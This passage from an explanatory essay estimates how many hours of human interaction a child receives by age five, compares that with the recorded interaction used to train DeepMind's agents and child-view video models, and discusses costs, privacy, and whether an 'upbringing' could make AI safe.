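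The project soon exceeded this limit. The Playroom and Playhouse recordings together last 35,100 clock hours, or eight years of waking life. If DeepMind's total of more than 25 years also refers to clock time, the whole project recorded about ten times as many hours as a child spends awake in their first five years.

### Hours of company and hours of conversation

Children spend most of their waking hours doing something other than talking with an adult. Researchers measure the time spent talking by having a child wear a small audio recorder all day.

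*Care Across Contexts*, a study of infants born prematurely, collected recordings averaging about 15 hours. About seven hours remained after the researchers removed sleep and stretches without speech to the child. Those hours were still mostly pauses, since they contained about 1,700 words an hour addressed to the child, which would take about 11 minutes to say at 150 words a minute.

*A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* (Bunce, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2024) measured how much speech young children hear, using random clips from day-long recordings of 69 children under three. The children were growing up with North American English, British English, Argentinian Spanish, Tseltal (a Mayan language of Mexico) or Yélî Dnye (a language of Papua New Guinea). People spoke directly to the child for an average of 3.66 minutes an hour. The children also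 heard 10.08 minutes an hour of speech addressed to adults.

Extending these rates to the age of five gives a rough idea of the scale:

| Experience by age five | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 21,900 | 12 hours a day |
| Periods with speech to the child, including pauses | 12,800 | 7 hours a day |
| Speech addressed to adults nearby | 3,700 | 10.08 minutes per waking hour |
| Speech addressed to the child | 1,300 | 3.66 minutes per waking hour |

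The second row is the least certain, because it assumes that premature infants are typical and that their days stay the same for five years. The last row is firmer, at least up to the age of three, since Bunce and colleagues found no sign that people spoke to children more as they grew older. But the averages for individual children varied widely, from zero to just over 10 minutes an hour.

### How little direct speech a child can manage with

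People in some communities speak to young children much less than average. Bunce and colleagues cite estimates as low as half a minute an hour for the Tsimane' of Bolivia, which would come to about 180 hours by age five. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* cites a study in which toddlers heard 55 utterances an hour addressed to them in a Yucatec Mayan community and 605 in Chicago.

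Differences this large depend partly on how researchers count. In the five-language comparison, only the children learning Yélî Dnye differed significantly from the North American children, and only after the analysis adjusted for the number of people talking. The children learning Yélî Dnye had about six other talkers around them, compared with fewer than two for the North Americans. Each talker spoke to them less, but the total amount of speech addressed to them was similar. Each set of recordings covered only nine or ten children, so the comparison could easily have missed real differences.

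Children in communities where adults seldom speak to them still reach the main language milestones at roughly the same age as other children, although their vocabulary may depend more than those milestones on how much people speak to them. A child may therefore need only a few hundred hours of speech addressed to them, as long as they overhear plenty of other speech.

Children who hear more adult speech do tend to produce more speech themselves. Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues (2023), in *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents*, analysed more than 2,500 day-long recordings from 12 countries. According to Medical Xpress' *Study analyzes what babies hear, say on six continents* (2023), children produced 27 more vocalisations an hour for every 100 adult vocalisations they heard. The mother's level of education made no significant difference. The study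 cannot show that adult talk causes the extra speech, because a child who babbles a lot also gets more replies, and talkative parents may pass on a genetic tendency to talk.

The best partners may be other children. Schick and Stoll (2025), in *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*, recorded 12 children in the Shipibo-Konibo community of the Peruvian Amazon. The children heard 3.9 minutes of speech addressed to them per hour, almost half of it from other children. From the age of two, other children's speech was a better predictor of how often a child used a word than adults' speech was. This may be partly because children who play together talk about the same things. Even so, much of what a child hears comes from unpaid partners who are still learning themselves.

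### Comparing the words

Setters in the Playhouse typed about 9.7 million words over 310,075 episodes, averaging 3.98 instructions per episode and 7.88 words per instruction. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) cites an estimate that children hear about 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in their first four years. At that rate, the setters typed about as many words as a child hears in two years.

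Estimates of how many words children hear vary too much for an exact comparison. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives a range of 100,000 to one million words a month. It would take a child eight years to hear the Playhouse total at the low end of that range and ten months at the high end.

A child overhears many of those words, whereas setters addressed theirs to the solver. Read aloud at 150 words a minute, 9.7 million words would take about 1,080 hours. The average child in Bunce and colleagues' study would need about four years to hear that much speech addressed to them. DeepMind's Playhouse recordings alone therefore supply nearly an early childhood's worth of such speech.

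The language covered a much narrower range of topics than children hear. Almost all of it was instructions or questions about objects in a house, and it referred to what was there at the time. Adults also talk to children about yesterday, about people who have left the room and about why they can't have another biscuit.

### What the hours lacked

A parent's response to a baby's sound depends on that sound, and the baby's next sound depends on the response. The Playroom and Playhouse recordings contain many such exchanges, but they were between two people. The agent learned from the solver's view of these exchanges, and nothing it did could change how the setter responded.

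People responded to the agent in the later sessions, but it was trained afterwards, mostly on replayed recordings of setters. None of these hours produced a lasting change in the agent's behavior while the person who had prompted the change was still there.

The interaction also lacked continuity. A child spends years with the same few people, who remember what the child could do last week and expect a little more today. Playroom partners changed every hour. Players on the Minecraft server of He and colleagues had longer histories with one another, but none of them were AI agents.

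It is less clear whether a learner needs tasks that gradually become harder. Frank notes that parents do not usually fine-tune their speech to a child's level, and that sorting training text by age or simplicity has not improved language models. A gradual increase in difficulty seems to matter more for physical tasks than for language, because an agent that always fails has nothing to learn from. SIMA 2 mastered the crafting menu in *ASKA* only after Gemini set it extra practice.

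Children also have more at stake in their interactions than the solvers or the agent did. A child who asks for water is thirsty, and one who grabs another child's toy may lose a playmate for the afternoon. The solvers' pay did not depend on where the toy robot ended up, and an agent that copied them learned only that people tended to pick it up.

### What one child's view can teach a machine

Some researchers have put cameras on children's heads and trained networks on the video. The SAYCam collection follows three children from 6 to 32 months of age. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports a total of 472 hours, recorded at about two hours a week, so the video covers roughly 2% of each child's waking life. A newer collection, BabyView, had 868 hours from 34 children in one release and about 1,500 hours in the next.

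A network can learn to link some words to objects from even a small part of one child's experience. Vong and colleagues earlier trained a network on 61 hours of video from one SAYCam child. It learned to match each video frame with the words spoken at the time, much as MIA learned to match images with instructions. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) repeated this with all three children. In the test, the network received a word such as "ball" and had to choose the right picture from four. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned to link words to objects, although they learned better from some children's recordings than from others.

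A network can learn a lot about physical objects from video alone. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on pairs of BabyView frames less than half a second apart. The network was given the whole first frame and a tenth of the second frame, and had to predict the rest. To do this well, it had to infer which parts of the scene belonged together and how they were moving.

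The researchers could then query the network by altering an image. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they shifted one small patch of the cup and checked which other pixels the network predicted would move with it. Given two views from slightly different positions, the network correctly identified the farther of two points more than 90% of the time. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks.

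Language took more data. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small language models on speech from 20 BabyView families. One model was tested on picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, where guessing would score 50%. It averaged 55% when trained on one family's speech and scored 67% when trained on speech from all 20. On a test of everyday knowledge, it stayed at 50%. The 20 families together supplied only 2.8 million words and word pieces, about seven months of listening at 13,000 words a day, so these results do not rule out that a whole childhood of speech could teach more.

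These models can also generalize poorly beyond the few homes in their training video. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports that a model trained on SAYCam, which recorded children from four homes, did very poorly on first-person video from 923 adults and other participants at 74 sites, even on questions about objects it had seen.

Two differences from childhood limit all this work. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) points out that earlier models trained on the recordings several times in shuffled order, while a child experiences each moment once. A head camera also records what the child saw but not the commands the child's brain sent to its muscles, so a network cannot copy the child's actions directly. DeepMind's recordings include actions and child-view recordings include lasting relationships, but no collection described here has both.

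### Why a machine may need more than a child

The number of hours a child needs is a good guide only if a machine learns as much from each hour, and Frank's study gives reason to doubt this. It used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say at different ages. In its model, the odds that a child produces a particular word grow with age *t* as

odds ∝ *t*^κ

If κ is 1, every hour of listening counts equally, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds that the child says a given word. Estimates of κ for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, the odds rise about 1,550-fold between a child's first and second birthdays. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

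Frank then trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. The models' exponents were close to 1, meaning that, unlike children, they did not get better at learning as they trained.

MIA fell in between. It needed up to 12 hours of recordings, or about 570 requests, to learn "drum". If a preschooler needs five examples, MIA needed up to about 100 times as many. The gap is larger for language models trained from scratch. Feng and colleagues estimate that modern models train on 10¹² to 10¹³ words, compared with 10⁷ to 10⁸ for a young child, so the ratio is at least 10,000.

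An agent built on such a model doesn't have to learn English from its human partners, so the ratio for what it still has to learn could be much smaller. Nobody has measured that ratio, so any estimate of the cost has to cover a wide range.

### What it would take to supply the hours

Suppose one person interacts with the learner whenever it is running, at the $20 an hour OpenAI paid its Minecraft players. The learner doesn't sleep, so people can work in shifts around the clock. A full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year.

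| Experience supplied | Person-hours | Years of full-time work | Pay | Calendar time, one learner | Calendar time, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the direct speech of one childhood | 1,300 | 0.7 | $27,000 | 8 weeks | 1.3 hours |
| One childhood to age five | 21,900 | 12 | $440,000 | 2.5 years | 22 hours |
| Ten childhoods | 219,000 | 122 | $4.4 million | 25 years | 9 days |
| 1,000 childhoods | 21.9 million | 12,200 | $438 million | 2,500 years | 2.5 years |

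Developers could afford the pay in the first three rows, and DeepMind's project was already about the size of the third. Raters, managers, software and discarded sessions would add to the cost, and recording two people at a time would double it. The last row would need about 4,900 full-time employees for two and a half years, which would be a large undertaking but possible for a big company.

Running more copies shortens the calendar time but doesn't reduce the person-hours. A game engine can run faster than real time while an agent practises alone, but a person still takes several seconds to understand what the agent did and type a reply. Getting more human interaction in a day requires employing more people or giving each person several learners to look after.

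Developers can copy a trained network as often as they like, so one upbringing can serve every copy. If a million people use the network, the $440,000 childhood costs 44 cents per user and the $438 million one costs $438. Developers could therefore justify spending much more on a machine's upbringing than any family could afford to spend on a child's.

Parallel learning would be harder than the table suggests. Together, 1,000 copies would accumulate a childhood's worth of interaction in 22 hours, but no copy would have known anyone for longer than a day. The copies could combine what they learned only when the developers retrained the network, so if one copy learned to stack blocks, the others couldn't use that skill until then.

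Human feedback also goes out of date as the agent changes, so the hours have to come in rounds. Let *H* be the 21,900 hours of one childhood, *k* the number of childhoods the learner needs, and *N* the number of copies. If there are *R* rounds and each takes time *d* for rating and retraining, the total time is

*T* = *kH*/*N* + *Rd*

Suppose developers collect ten childhoods' worth of interaction using 1,000 copies of an agent and, for illustration, split it into 100 rounds with a week of retraining after each. The interaction would take nine days in total, and the retraining would take 100 weeks. Adding another 1,000 copies would save less than five days. To finish much sooner, the developers would need fewer rounds or faster retraining. The live training methods that robotics groups have developed could help make retraining faster.

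If learning depends on a long relationship with the same people, extra copies of the learner don't help. One person working full time can spend 1,800 hours a year with a learner, so 21,900 hours with that person would take about 12 years. Five people could cover every hour of the day for two and a half years, and each would know the learner about as well as they would know a colleague.

### Chatbot users as a source

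People already talk to popular chatbots without being paid. If a million users of one company's chatbot each spent ten minutes a day, they would supply about 167,000 hours daily, or more than seven childhoods' worth. In Facebook's experiment with the LIGHT game, volunteers supplied useful conversation for about a fifth of what crowdworkers cost.

Most of these hours are the wrong kind for an embodied agent. In a typed conversation, the user can't see the agent reach for the wrong cup or point to the right one. Users also have their own purposes and are unlikely to spend an evening teaching an unskilled agent to put things on shelves. They won't give it any time until it is useful, or at least entertaining.

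A chatbot could offer the lasting relationships that the Playroom lacked, because some people return to it every day and tell it about their lives. But users have the most reason to keep this kind of information private, and a network trained on it might reveal one person's secrets to another. Developers can reduce the risk by asking permission, removing names and keeping each user's history separate from the shared network. But if they keep the histories separate, only one user's copy of the chatbot can learn from each relationship.

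Recording a shared physical space would be even more intrusive, because a camera on a household robot films visitors and children as well as the person who agreed to the terms. Even the families who volunteered for the SAYCam and BabyView studies recorded only a small part of their lives.

### Would an upbringing make a machine grow up?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed building a program like a child's mind and educating it, instead of writing the program for an adult mind by hand. He estimated that writing the adult program would take about 60 people 50 years, or 3,000 person-years. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, and guessed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child. If a child has one companion for every waking hour, that is 12 person-years of full-time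 work by the age of five, far less than 3,000.

Turing did not expect reward and punishment alone to be enough to teach a machine. A teacher who could only approve or disapprove would need far too long to convey anything complicated, so the machine also had to understand instructions. DeepMind's team reached much the same conclusion 70 years later, when it trained agents to copy people before training them with feedback.

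Some researchers see an upbringing as a way to make AI safe as well as capable. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger and colleagues (2015) argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn the full range of things people can, would start out like a baby, with little knowledge and few resources. In their view, researchers could therefore give it any education they chose while it was still in the laboratory, including one intended to prevent it from rebelling.

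Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this puts too much weight on experience. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes writes that it is tempting but mistaken to think that raising an AGI that learns the way the human brain does in a loving human family is enough to make it safe. One of the two paths is to find out which innate drives produce people's social and moral intuitions, modify them where necessary and build them into the AGI. The AGI's experiences would still matter, but they would act on those drives.

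In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes accepts that people learn their beliefs and goals during their lives, through a form of reinforcement learning that starts from a blank state. He also accepts that personality depends considerably on genes and very little on parenting within the normal range of families. These two views are compatible if the child's own brain produces the reward. For example, praising a child for sharing reinforces sharing only if the child already enjoys approval.

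This is a good objection to the notebook analogy, which includes blank pages but nothing that determines what the child will want to write on them. It is weaker evidence that hours of company don't matter. The family studies exclude severe neglect, so they compare children who all had a great deal of human contact. Their results are consistent with children needing some minimum amount, beyond which more makes little difference.

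Aw and colleagues distinguish innate ways of learning from innate knowledge. Their network started with a method of learning from video but no knowledge of objects, and a few hundred hours of video were enough for it to learn how objects hold together and move. A machine may therefore be able to do without much of the knowledge that some psychologists attribute to newborns. The result is not evidence about whether a machine needs a newborn's wish for company.

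DeepMind's agents had no built-in drives, so they can't settle the question either. An agent trained by copying and feedback fetches the duck because solvers fetched ducks and raters approved, and it has no need of its own that a setter could satisfy or neglect. Its success shows that hours of human interaction can teach a machine to do what people ask. To find out whether interaction can also shape what a machine cares about, researchers would have to give the same hours of it to learners with different built-in drives, and none of these projects tried that.
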